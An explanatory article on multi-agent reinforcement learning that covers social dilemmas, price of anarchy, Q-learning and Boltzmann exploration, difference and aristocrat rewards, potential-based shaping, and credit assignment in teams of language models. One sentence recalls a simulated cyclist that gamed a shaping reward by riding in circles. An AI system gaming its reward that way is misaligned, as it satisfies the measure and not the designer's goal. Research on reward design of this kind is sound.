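# How individual learning rules and reward design shape collective outcomes in multi-agent reinforcement learning

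## Learning rules, rewards and collective outcomes

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. Each agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually favours the actions that have brought the highest rewards. Robots sharing a warehouse floor can learn this way, as can programs trading in the same electronic market. Each agent's rewards depend on what the others do, and the group can end up with far less than its members could have obtained together.

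The designer of a multi-agent reinforcement learning system chooses the agents' rewards and their learning rules. Reward design means choosing what each agent earns reward for, so that learning leads to a result the designer wants. For example, a warehouse robot might earn a point for every order it completes itself, or for every order that any robot completes. The learning rule is the procedure by which an agent changes its behaviour after each reward, including how it explores actions that do not currently look best. Under either reward scheme, the robot's learning rule could make it try unfamiliar routes often or rarely.

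### Agents and games

An agent is a decision-maker that observes at least part of its environment and chooses from a set of actions. Its policy assigns a probability to each action, given what the agent has observed. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) introduces the possible settings starting with the simplest. In a one-shot game, all agents act once, at the same time, and their combined actions determine each agent's reward. A repeated game is the same one-shot game played many times, so a policy can respond to earlier rounds. The tit-for-tat policy, for example, copies the other player's last action.

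A stochastic game adds a state that changes with the agents' actions. The textbook's running example is a foraging task in which robots move around a grid collecting items. Each robot and each item has a level, and robots next to an item can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the item's. The state records where everything is and which items remain. If all the robots get a point whenever any of them collects something, their interests are identical. In chess the players' interests are exactly opposed, and most games of practical interest fall between these extremes.

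Much of the theory uses a simple repeated game with two agents, two actions and no memory. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) studies learners that may play the same game millions of times but whose policies ignore the previous round. Past rounds affect such an agent only through its accumulated value estimates, so it cannot retaliate against a particular defection as tit-for-tat does.

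### Equilibrium and social welfare

Goll and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent either cooperates or defects. In each cell below, the first number is the reward of the agent choosing the row and the second is the other agent's.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns an agent 5 instead of 3 if the other agent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Since defecting earns more either way, two agents who each consider only their own reward both defect and get 1 apiece. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Social welfare, the sum of all agents' rewards, is 2 at this equilibrium and 6 under mutual cooperation. Games like this, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but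 all are worse off when all do so, are called social dilemmas.

Welfare in this sense doesn't measure how rewards are distributed. When one agent defects and the other cooperates, the rewards sum to 5, much more than under mutual defection, even though the cooperator gets nothing. Albrecht and colleagues offer the product of the rewards as a simple measure of fairness. By that measure, the unequal outcome scores 0, mutual defection 1 and mutual cooperation 9.

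The stag hunt goes wrong for another reason. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which one can catch alone. Albrecht and colleagues give it these rewards:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, since neither hunter gains by switching to hare, and its welfare of 8 is the highest available. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to stag alone drops from 2 to 0, but its welfare is only 4. In a third equilibrium, each hunts stag with probability 2/3, and welfare falls between the two. Stag is the riskier choice. Hare guarantees at least 2, while stag yields more on average only if the other hunter chooses it more than two-thirds of the time. Against a partner who picks at random, stag yields 2 on average and hare 2.5. Learners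 behave almost randomly at first, which is why the textbook warns that they can drift towards hare. Once both favour hare, each has good reason to keep hunting it.

Two ratios summarise such gaps. The price of anarchy is the best possible social welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability divides it by the welfare of the best equilibrium instead. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2018) defines both this way for games with two agents and two actions. The prisoner's dilemma has a single equilibrium, so both ratios are 6/2 = 3. In the stag hunt, the price of anarchy is 8/4 = 2 and the price of stability is 8/8 = 1. The stag hunt is therefore easier for a designer in one respect, because the best outcome is already stable and the agents only have to reach it. The prisoner's dilemma has no good equilibrium to steer towards unless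 someone changes the rewards.

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced the idea of the price of anarchy in *Worst-case Equilibria* (2009 version) to study how much performance a shared network loses when its users act selfishly. Lecture notes from MIT explain why a second ratio is useful. The price of anarchy depends only on the worst equilibrium, so one terrible equilibrium makes a game look bad even if it has many good ones and the players would probably reach one of those.

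Both ratios need careful interpretation. Adding 10 to every reward in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't change the incentives, but it lowers the price of anarchy from 3 to 26/22, or about 1.2. When the equilibria are Nash equilibria, both ratios depend only on the rewards, so they can't be used to predict which equilibrium a pair of learners will reach, or whether they will reach one.

### Q-learning and exploration

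To answer that, one needs a learning rule, and the one that recurs most often in this literature is Q-learning, which Watkins introduced for single learners. The agent keeps a Q-value for each action, a running estimate of how much reward the action will bring. After taking action *a* and receiving reward *r*, it revises the estimate for that action:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(b) - Q(a)\,\right]$$

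The bracket measures the error in the old estimate. Its first term is the reward the agent has just received. The second, max Q(b), is the highest of the agent's current Q-values and serves as an estimate of what it can expect from the next round onwards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much that future counts. The old estimate is then subtracted. The learning rate α sets the share of the error that the agent corrects in one step, so an α of 0.1 corrects a tenth of it and an α of 1 discards the old estimate entirely. In a stochastic game, each Q-value belongs to a pair of state and action, and the maximum is taken over the actions available in the next state.

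When the game has only one state, the discount factor is slightly odd to keep, since every round presents the same situation. Some researchers set it to 0, but Goll and colleagues keep it and interpret it as the agent's belief about how likely the game is to continue for another round. Keeping it inflates the estimates. For example, an agent that earns 3 from its best action in every round, with γ = 0.8, ends up with a Q-value of 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. The update also changes only the estimate for the action just taken, so the estimate for a rarely chosen action can stay out of date for a very long time.

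The agent must still turn its Q-values into behaviour. If it always took the action with the highest Q-value, it could get stuck on the first action that happened to yield a reward. Under ε-greedy exploration, it picks an action at random a fraction ε of the time and otherwise takes the one with the highest Q-value. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the higher-valued action with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05, because the random draw sometimes picks the higher-valued action too. Only the order of the Q-values matters here, so a tiny change in the estimates can move an action's probability from 0.05 to 0.95.

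Boltzmann exploration responds smoothly. The agent chooses each action with probability

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/T}}$$

where T, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. With two actions, only the difference between the Q-values counts. If one action's Q-value is higher by 1, the agent picks it with probability 0.73 at T = 1, with probability 0.52 at T = 10, and almost always at T = 0.1. Theorists often describe such learners with a version of the replicator dynamics, an equation in which an action's probability grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average, and the resting points are quantal response equilibria, in which each agent's choice is the Boltzmann response to the others' choices.

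One round of the prisoner's dilemma shows the pieces working together. Take two Boltzmann learners with all Q-values at 0, T = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0. Each cooperates with probability 0.50, so the four possible outcomes are equally likely. Suppose both cooperate. Each receives 3, and the Q-value of cooperating rises to 0 + 0.1 × (3 − 0) = 0.3. The probability of cooperating in the next round becomes 1/(1 + e^(−0.3)), or about 0.57. The same arithmetic covers the other cases:

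| First round | Agent's reward | Change in its Q-values | Its probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | Cooperate: 0 to 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Both defect | 1 | Defect: 0 to 0.1 | 0.48 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 5 | Defect: 0 to 0.5 | 0.38 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | 0 | None | 0.50 |

Averaged over the four outcomes, the probability of cooperating falls to 0.48. But for a pair that happened to cooperate, the chance that both cooperate again has risen from 0.25 to 0.33. If they do, the Q-value of cooperating rises to 0.57 and each agent's probability of cooperating rises to 0.64. In the last row, the exploited cooperator learns nothing because it expected 0 and got 0. If its estimate had started at 3, the same outcome would have lowered it to 2.7. Starting values can therefore affect what the agents learn from their early encounters.

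### Why learning together is harder

When a single agent uses Q-learning in a stationary environment, its Q-values are guaranteed to converge to those of the best policy under certain conditions. An environment is stationary if the same action in the same state always carries the same probabilities of reward and of the next state. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and its learning rate must shrink slowly enough that the rates sum to infinity but fast enough that their squares have a finite sum. A rate of 1/k at the k-th trial of an action satisfies both requirements on the learning rate. In practice, people often use a constant rate, which gives up the strict guarantee but tends to learn faster.

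A second learner breaks that assumption. In independent learning, the simplest multi-agent approach, every agent runs a single-agent rule and treats the others as part of its environment. Suppose one of the two Boltzmann learners from the earlier example cooperates with probability p. For the other agent, cooperating is then worth 3p on average and defecting is worth 1 + 4p. Before the first round, p is 0.50, so the two actions are worth 1.5 and 3. After a round of mutual cooperation, p is 0.57 and the values are about 1.7 and 3.3. The rules of the game haven't changed, but both values the agent is trying to estimate have, partly in response to its own last action.

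Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that even an agent that keeps its own policy fixed can see its expected return change, because the other agents are updating theirs. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that in ordinary reinforcement learning, a lone learner only has to converge to a fixed optimal strategy, and that most of what is known about that case no longer holds once several agents adapt at the same time.

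It is only partly known when independent learners converge. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: A Selective Overview of Theories and Algorithms*, note that they may fail to converge outside a few special settings, though they often perform acceptably in practice. For independent Q-learning, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists two open questions, which assumptions would ensure convergence and what the agents would converge to. Existing guarantees cover restricted classes of game, in some cases only those with two agents and two actions.

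Independent learners do not always fail, however. Albrecht and colleagues trained two independent Q-learners on an 11-by-11 foraging grid with a light item that either agent could collect alone and a heavy one that needed both. Over 50 training runs, the agents learned the best joint plan, in which one goes straight to the heavy item and waits while the other collects the light one on the way. They also learned faster than a single central Q-learner that chose both agents' actions, because the central learner had to explore 36 action combinations in each state, while each independent agent had only six actions.

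A central learner avoids the moving-target problem. If it were given the sum of the rewards in the prisoner's dilemma, its payoffs would be 6, 5, 5 and 2, and mutual cooperation would be its best choice. But the number of combined actions grows quickly, from 216 for three foraging robots to 7,776 for five, and there may be no one who can choose for all the cars on a public road or all the rival firms in a market. When agents must learn separately, the group's outcome depends on their individual rewards and learning rules.

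On one view, rewards determine the collective outcome, so a designer should work on what each agent receives. For instance, the designer could give each agent a difference reward, which is the group's result minus what it would have been if that agent had been absent or taken a fixed default action. On a second view, the learning rule determines the outcome, because agents with identical rewards can reach very different outcomes depending on how they update their estimates and how much they explore. On a third view, a designer has to choose the rewards and learning rule together, since rewards that lead one kind of learner to a good collective outcome may lead another kind to a different one.

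## The case for designing the rewards

If agents are good at finding whatever earns them reward, the group's result depends mainly on the rewards, and the designer's task is to choose them well. The fullest statement of this view is David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer's *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999). Both worked at NASA, and their examples include satellite constellations, planetary rovers and communication network traffic.

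Most sciences of collective behaviour start from how individuals act and work out what the group will do. Wolpert and Tumer's designer faces the inverse problem, and starts from a desired result for the group and works back to the individuals. Governments face a version of this problem when they write antitrust law, but a law can only add penalties to the aims people already have, whereas the designer of artificial agents can choose the whole reward.

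Wolpert and Tumer concentrate on rewards because large systems are hard to model in detail, and hand-tuned ones tend to break when conditions change. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adapts by itself, so they take the algorithm as given. They assume only that it is "good enough", meaning that each agent usually ends up doing about as well as it can, given what the others do.

### Rewards that agree with the group's utility

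The group's utility, G, is whatever quantity the designer wants to maximize. It can be social welfare or something that no agent receives, such as the scientific value of the data a fleet of rovers sends home. Wolpert and Tumer call an agent's private reward factored if, with the other agents' actions fixed, any change in the agent's action that raises its reward also raises G, and any change that lowers its reward also lowers G.

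The rewards in the prisoner's dilemma aren't factored when G is social welfare, because an agent that switches from cooperating to defecting against a cooperator raises its own reward from 3 to 5 but lowers G from 6 to 5.

One remedy is to give every agent G itself, which is factored by definition. Another is to give each agent G minus some quantity that its own action can't affect. Write *aᵢ* for agent *i*'s action and *a₋ᵢ* for everyone else's. The reward is then

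$$g_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - D(a_{-i})$$

If the agent switches to another action *a′ᵢ* and the others keep theirs, D has the same value before and after, so it cancels:

$$g_i(a'_i, a_{-i}) - g_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = G(a'_i, a_{-i}) - G(a_i, a_{-i})$$

The agent's reward changes by the same amount as G, whatever function D is. Wolpert and Tumer also prove more generally that a reward is factored if and only if, for any fixed actions of the other agents, it is an increasing function of G.

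The difference reward is G − D, where D is G recalculated without agent *i* or with its default action. Wolpert and Tumer call it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the default is defection, defecting always earns 0, while cooperating earns 6 − 5 = 1 against a cooperator and 5 − 2 = 3 against a defector, so cooperation becomes the better action in both cases.

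Factored rewards also change which outcomes are stable. The combination of actions with the highest G is always a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can improve on it. Worse equilibria can remain if two agents must change their actions at once to reach a better outcome, as when both hunters in the stag hunt are after hares.

### Rewards that an agent can learn from

When every agent in a large group receives G as its reward, each one has trouble telling how its own action affected that reward. Suppose one of 168 agents switches to a better action while the other 167 are also experimenting. G may well fall that week, and the agent then lowers its estimate of the better action. *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer and Agogino, 2002) compares this to paying staff in stock options. Employees of a small company can see how their work moves the share price, but employees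 of a large one mostly can't.

Wolpert and Tumer measure the problem with a ratio they call learnability, which is how much an agent's reward changes when it changes its own action, divided by how much that reward changes when the other agents change theirs. Subtracting D from G doesn't change the numerator, because D doesn't depend on the agent's action. It can make the denominator much smaller if D rises and falls with the others' actions much as G does.

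A reward that depended only on the agent's own action would have infinite learnability, but in general it can't also be factored. In Wolpert and Tumer's example, two agents each choose a number, and G is the product. Whether raising one number increases G depends on the sign of the other, so a reward that ignores the other agent will sometimes favor a change that lowers G.

The best D, on this measure, is the average of G over the agent's own possible actions, each weighted by the probability πᵢ(b) that the agent takes it:

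$$g_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_b \pi_i(b)\, G(b, a_{-i})$$

This reward is called the "aristocrat utility". Tumer and Wolpert report in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that, under mild approximations, it maximises learnability among rewards of the form G minus D. It is awkward to use, however, because the average is weighted by the agent's current action probabilities, which change once the agent starts learning from the new reward. The average is also hard to compute for long tasks. Tumer and Agogino note that four actions and ten steps already give 4¹⁰ possible sequences, or about a million.

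### The crowded bar

A bar example illustrates the difference between these rewards. When n people attend, the night is worth G = n·exp(−n/3), so an empty bar is dull and a packed one is unpleasant. Anyone who stays home earns 0.

| People attending (n) | G | Difference reward of the last to arrive | Equal share of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | +0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1.03 | +0.31 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1.10 | +0.08 | 0.37 |
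| 4 | 1.05 | −0.05 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.94 | −0.11 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.36 | −0.09 | 0.04 |

The night's total value, G, is highest with three guests. Under the difference reward, the third person gains about 0.08 by going and the fourth would lose about 0.05, so the fourth stays at home. If the guests split G equally instead, the fourth still gets 0.26 by going, and so goes. An equal share is always positive, so if ten people could go, all ten would, and G would fall to 0.36. The equal shares add up to G, so private rewards can sum to what the designer wants to maximize and still lead to a poor outcome.

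The aristocrat utility favors the same action as the difference reward. If two others are there and a third person goes half the time, G averages about 1.07. Going then earns about +0.04 and staying home about −0.04, so the gap between the two actions is still 0.08.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, simulated a larger version with 168 agents. Each week every agent picked one of seven nights, and a night with x guests was worth x·exp(−x/6), which peaks at six guests. The agents used Boltzmann exploration with a temperature that fell over time. The experimenters tested each reward in 50 runs with the same learning settings.

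In week 2000, G was typically 13.05 with the difference reward, 6.01 when every agent received G, and 3.25 with equal shares. Agents that received G eventually reached the best outcome, but they took 6,500 weeks, over 30 times as long as agents with difference rewards. In a variant where only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, about five times as long as agents with difference rewards. With equal shares, results got worse as the agents learned.

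There are too many agents to give every night a good crowd, so the best outcome puts six guests on each of six nights and the remaining 132 agents on the seventh. The difference reward keeps this arrangement stable because an agent on the packed night gets almost 0, while joining a good night as its seventh guest would get it about −0.03. With equal shares, that seventh guest would get 0.31, so the agents spread out until every night is overcrowded. G does not include how unpleasant the seventh night is for the 132, so a designer who cared about that would have to add it.

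Wolpert and colleagues put the learnability of the difference reward at about 11 times that of G in this problem, but Wolpert and Tumer's formula gives a ratio of about 23 for 168 agents spread evenly over the week. An agent's difference reward depends only on attendance on the night it chose, because the other six nights cancel out.

These simulations are good evidence that rewards matter, because the learning rule was the same throughout and was one that Wolpert and Tumer call "extremely primitive". The simulations also show that correct incentives aren't sufficient. Under both G and the difference reward, an agent gains only by helping the group, but at week 2000 one group was performing twice as well as the other. The reward must also be learnable, because real learners work from noisy samples.

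### Choosing what to subtract

Tumer and Agogino extended the approach to agents that must plan a sequence of moves. Their simulated rovers crossed a grid collecting tokens of different values, each of which could be collected only once. In one test, 40 rovers had 20 steps on a 20-by-20 grid with the most valuable tokens in one corner. Rovers that earned only what they collected all headed for that corner and did worse than rovers moving at random. Rovers that received G learned slowly, while those that received difference rewards did well.

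A difference reward credits an agent only for what it adds to the group's total. Suppose two rovers can collect two tokens, worth 10 and 5. If both go for the larger token and the second rover gets there just before the first, the first collects nothing and the group gets 10. The second rover's difference reward is 0, because the first would have collected that token anyway. If the second rover goes for the smaller token instead, its difference reward is 5 and the group gets 15.

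The choice of default action affects how well this works. Comparing a rover with an imaginary one that took an average of all possible moves gave nearly the best possible result. Comparing it with no rover at all gave somewhat worse results, and the difference was clear with 100 rovers. The aristocrat utility should have been best in theory, but Tumer and Agogino had to approximate it by assuming that all moves were equally likely, and it did no better than the comparison with no rover.

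In a simpler problem, Tumer and Wolpert had 100 agents each decide whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, with the aim of making the errors cancel. The agents used Boltzmann exploration at a fixed temperature and had only 200 steps. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the aristocrat utility did best, followed by a simple search that kept only improvements, while agents receiving G had difficulty learning. With 1,000 agents, the gap between the aristocrat utility and the search grew to a factor of about twenty. None of the other methods, including the difference reward, improved much faster than random choice as the number of agents grew.

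Designing difference rewards also requires some knowledge of which agents affect which others. The proof that these rewards are factored assumes that the subtracted term leaves out everything the agent influences, including other agents' later actions. Wolpert and Tumer tested what happens when a designer gets this wrong. In their set-up, each "leader" has two followers who always attend the same night as the leader. Suppose there are two nights, and G is 1 if all three attend night 1 and 0 if all three attend night 0. If the subtracted term uses night 0 as the default for all three, the leader earns 1 − 0 = 1 for choosing night 1, as it should.

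If the designer forgets to reset the followers along with the leader, the calculation compares the real outcome with an impossible one, where the leader is at night 0 and the followers are at night 1. If G assigns that impossible case a value of 2, the leader earns 1 − 2 = −1 for choosing night 1 and learns to choose the worse night.

In 50 simulated runs with rewards built to bring out this problem, performance started badly and got worse. Wolpert and Tumer then added a program that checked at week 500 which agents' attendance had moved together. It included each agent's two closest matches in that agent's calculation, and G quickly rose to its maximum. The designer therefore doesn't need to know in advance about influences that can be found in the data.

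### Potential-based reward shaping

Difference rewards help an agent tell its own contribution from everyone else's. Learners also struggle when rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. Careless shaping can backfire. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, recall a simulated cyclist that earned extra reward for staying balanced and learned to ride in circles, never reaching its destination.

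Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), its potential, for how promising it looks. An agent that moves from s to s′ receives an extra

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the agent's discount factor. When the agent adds up these extras over time, each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and everything cancels except the first:

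$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every policy's total reward therefore shifts by the same amount, which depends only on where the agent started. The ranking of policies doesn't change, so the Nash equilibria stay the same. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved this in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* for any number of agents, whether or not all of them receive the extra reward.

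They also proved that shaping a Q-learner has the same effect on its behaviour as starting its Q-values at the potentials. As the prisoner's dilemma example showed, starting values affect what agents learn from their early encounters. Shaping can therefore change which equilibrium a group reaches, even though it can't create or remove one.

Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a two-agent game. The first agent chooses either a safe reward of 9 or a risky branch, where the agents get 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they don't. Over 100 runs, two ε-greedy Q-learners without shaping reached the outcome worth 10 about 72% of the time. Adding a shaping potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%, while one that favoured mismatching lowered it to zero. In the second case, the agents settled on the safe 9 rather than the −10, because mismatching isn't an equilibrium. With a simple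 bonus for mismatching instead of a potential, the agents learned to mismatch.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves a converse of the guarantee, that any shaping reward without the potential-based form may change the equilibria of some game. Such a reward may still be safe in particular games. *ARMS* (2026), which generates shaping rewards automatically, relies on a proof that in deterministic environments, any replacement reward that preserves the original ordering keeps the same equilibria. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the potential-based form but uses vision to produce the potential.

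*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) stresses that the potential must depend on the state, not on the other agents' actions. Rewarding one agent for another's success changes the game.

### Credit in teams of language models

Teams of language models raise the same problem. One model might write a plan, another carry it out and a third check the answer, after which the team gets a single score. Credit assignment is the task of dividing that score among the contributors. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, covers 69 papers, but only six concern several agents. It relates some of the newest methods to difference rewards. Others use the Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over the different groups of teammates it could join.

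A designer can rewind language models to see what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, whereas with physical robots the designer would usually have to estimate it. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called C3, which returns to the point where an agent wrote a message, substitutes another message that the same agent might have written, and lets the rest of the team continue to the end. The credit for a message is the average score that follows it minus the average score that follows the alternatives.

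Chen and colleagues checked these credits against a reference that used 16 continuations for each message. With only four continuations, C3's ranking of the messages correlated at 0.69 with the reference, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A separate model trained on the same runs to predict the scores reached only 0.29. A two-agent team trained with C3 scored 8.28 points higher on a set of mathematics problems than one trained with MAGRPO, the stronger of the rival methods they tried.

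One choice of default is to delete an agent's message altogether, which leaves its teammates reading something they would never normally see. Chen and colleagues prove that this shifts the credit of every message the agent might have written at that point by the same amount, so it doesn't change the agent's incentives. But the shift differs between agents, which distorts comparisons between them.

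C3 works only if the transcript records everything that matters, because rewinding the text doesn't undo changes an agent has made in the outside world. The computation required also limits C3. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), another survey, notes that it grows with the length of the transcript and the number of messages. If only eight continuations can be run to assess five messages, each message gets fewer than two alternatives on average. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) aims to discourage free-riding with less computation, by building its comparisons largely from text the models have already generated.

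Individual credit seems to matter most when agents depend on each other. *COSAC* (2026) tested four small language models that answered science questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. When the team was rewarded for agreeing on the correct answer, individual credit led to a final reward of 0.910, compared with 0.838 for MA-GRPO. When the reward depended on individual correctness, MA-GRPO scored slightly higher, but within the margin of error. The experiment used only ten questions, so it is weak evidence about larger tasks.

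### When learners miss what the reward points to

The case for designing rewards depends on learners finding the behaviour that the rewards favour. Some theory suggests they can. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes a class of games in which independent policy-gradient learners converge to a Nash equilibrium in a reasonable time, though not necessarily to the best one. These learners adjust their action probabilities in the direction that raises their expected reward. The class includes games where all agents receive the same reward, and games where each agent receives a shared reward plus a term that depends only on its own action.

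Agents trained on a factored reward can do worse than agents trained on a selfish one. Devlin and colleagues placed four Q-learners near the centre of a grid, with four points of interest near the corners. Only the best observation of each point counted towards G. On a 10-by-10 grid, agents rewarded for all their own observations did about as well as agents with difference rewards. On a 100-by-100 grid, where actions sometimes failed and agents knew their position only roughly, the selfish agents did significantly better.

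A likely reason is that difference rewards were too rare. An agent earned one only when its view of a point was better than everyone else's, whereas a selfish agent earned something whenever it came near a point. The agents also had little reason to interfere with one another, so selfishness did the group little harm.

Adding a potential that encouraged the agents to move away from the centre improved the result of the difference reward by 196%, making it the best of any method tested. The reward already favoured a good outcome, but the agents needed help to find it. In another of the team's experiments, in which 100 agents spread themselves along a beach, shaping made learning with difference rewards 23.8 times faster. The speedup is less impressive because the potential directed each agent to a particular section of the beach.

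The benefit of the difference reward also depends on how randomly the agents choose. The small bar has ten possible guests, whose Q-values equal their average rewards. If every guest reliably chose the better action, three would go under the difference reward, giving a G of 1.10, and all ten would go under equal shares, giving 0.36. With Boltzmann exploration at T = 1, each guest goes with probability 0.48 under the difference reward, and G averages 0.92. The average is 0.87 under equal shares, and would be 0.91 if each guest decided by tossing a coin.

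At that temperature, a well-designed reward is barely better than no reward, because differences of 0.08 or 0.05 hardly affect the guests' choices. The designer could multiply every reward by 100, which would have the same effect as lowering T to 0.01. But to choose the right multiple, the designer would have to know how the agents explore.

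## The case that the learning rule decides

In the small bar, the same difference reward gave very different results depending on how randomly the guests chose. On the view that the learning rule decides the outcome, we should expect such differences in general, because a reward affects behaviour only through the procedure agents use to respond to it.

The prisoner's dilemma is a demanding test of this view, because defecting earns more whatever the other agent does. Suppose two agents play it repeatedly for the usual rewards of 3, 0, 5 and 1, and each sees only its own actions and rewards. Three simple learning rules lead to three different results:

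| Learning rule | Eventual probability of cooperating | Average reward per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross learning, in small steps | 0 | 1 |
| Boltzmann Q-learning at T = 1 | 0.227 | 1.63 |
| Bush–Mosteller learning with an aspiration of 2 | 1 | 3 |

All three make an agent more likely to repeat what has worked, a tendency that the psychologist Edward Thorndike observed in animals and named the law of effect. They differ in what counts as success and in whether the agent ever stops experimenting.

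### Cross learning

John Cross proposed his rule in 1973. The agent keeps no estimates of what its actions are worth, only a probability πᵢ for each action i. Rewards have to lie between 0 and 1, so in the prisoner's dilemma we can divide them all by 5. After taking action i and receiving reward r, the agent raises that action's probability and lowers the others in proportion:

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \pi_i + \alpha r (1-\pi_i), \qquad \pi_j \leftarrow \pi_j - \alpha r\,\pi_j \ \text{ for every other action } j$$

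Suppose the step size α is 0.5 and two agents each cooperate with probability 0.50. If both cooperate, each gets a scaled reward of 0.6, and the probability of cooperating rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.65. If both defect, each gets 0.2, and the probability of defecting rises to 0.55. Any reward above 0 makes the action that preceded it more likely, even if the outcome was poor.

To find where this leads on average, write rᵢ for the average reward of action i given how the other agent currently behaves. With probability πᵢ the agent takes action i, and πᵢ then rises by αrᵢ(1 − πᵢ) on average. With probability πⱼ it takes some other action j, and πᵢ falls by αrⱼπᵢ. Adding these up gives

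$$E[\Delta\pi_i] = \alpha\pi_i r_i(1-\pi_i) - \sum_{j\neq i}\alpha\pi_j r_j\pi_i = \alpha\,\pi_i\Big[r_i - \sum_j \pi_j r_j\Big]$$

The last sum is the agent's average reward, so this is the replicator equation. Biologists use the same equation to model a population in which types that are fitter than average become more common. In *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) proved that the learning process itself converges to the replicator dynamics as the steps become very small and frequent.

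In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other agent cooperates with probability q, defecting is better by (1 + 4q) − 3q = 1 + q on average. An agent's own probability of cooperating, p, therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -p(1-p)(1+q)$$

apart from a constant that sets the speed. This is negative whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1, so both agents drift to permanent defection and earn 1 each. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, simulated two Cross learners in this game with a step size of 0.001. From each starting point, the learners closely followed the path that the replicator equation predicts.

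With larger steps, luck can affect the outcome. Each round of mutual cooperation makes the next more likely, so a pair could in principle cooperate forever from the first round. If both agents start with a 0.50 probability of cooperating, the chance of this is about 2% with a step size of 0.5 and about three in a billion with a step size of 0.1.

A general result suggests that many other rules should also lead to defection. *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules* (2004) considers the many rules under which some aspect of the agent's performance improves each period, and shows that all of them are related to the replicator dynamics. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent improves its own expected reward by defecting more. A rule that sustains cooperation must therefore sometimes move an agent away from the action that gives it the highest expected reward.

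### Boltzmann Q-learning

Boltzmann Q-learning does this by never letting the agent stop exploring. With a discount factor of 0 and very small steps, each Q-value moves towards the action's current average reward:

$$\frac{dQ_i}{dt} = \alpha\,(r_i - Q_i)$$

The agent chooses action i with probability πᵢ proportional to exp(Qᵢ/T). Differentiating that formula gives

$$\frac{1}{\pi_i}\frac{d\pi_i}{dt} = \frac{1}{T}\Big[\frac{dQ_i}{dt} - \sum_k \pi_k\frac{dQ_k}{dt}\Big]$$

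The Q-values can now be eliminated. The Boltzmann formula implies that Qᵢ equals T ln πᵢ plus a term that is the same for every action, and that common term cancels. What remains is an equation in the probabilities alone:

$$\frac{d\pi_i}{dt} = \frac{\alpha}{T}\,\pi_i\Big[\underbrace{r_i - \sum_k\pi_k r_k}_{\text{replicator term}} \;-\; T\underbrace{\Big(\ln\pi_i - \sum_k\pi_k\ln\pi_k\Big)}_{\text{entropy term}}\Big]$$

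The replicator term raises the probability of actions that earn more than average, and the entropy term, weighted by T, raises the probability of actions that the agent rarely takes. Karl Tuyls and his co-authors derived a version of this equation in 2003 and compared the two terms to selection and mutation.

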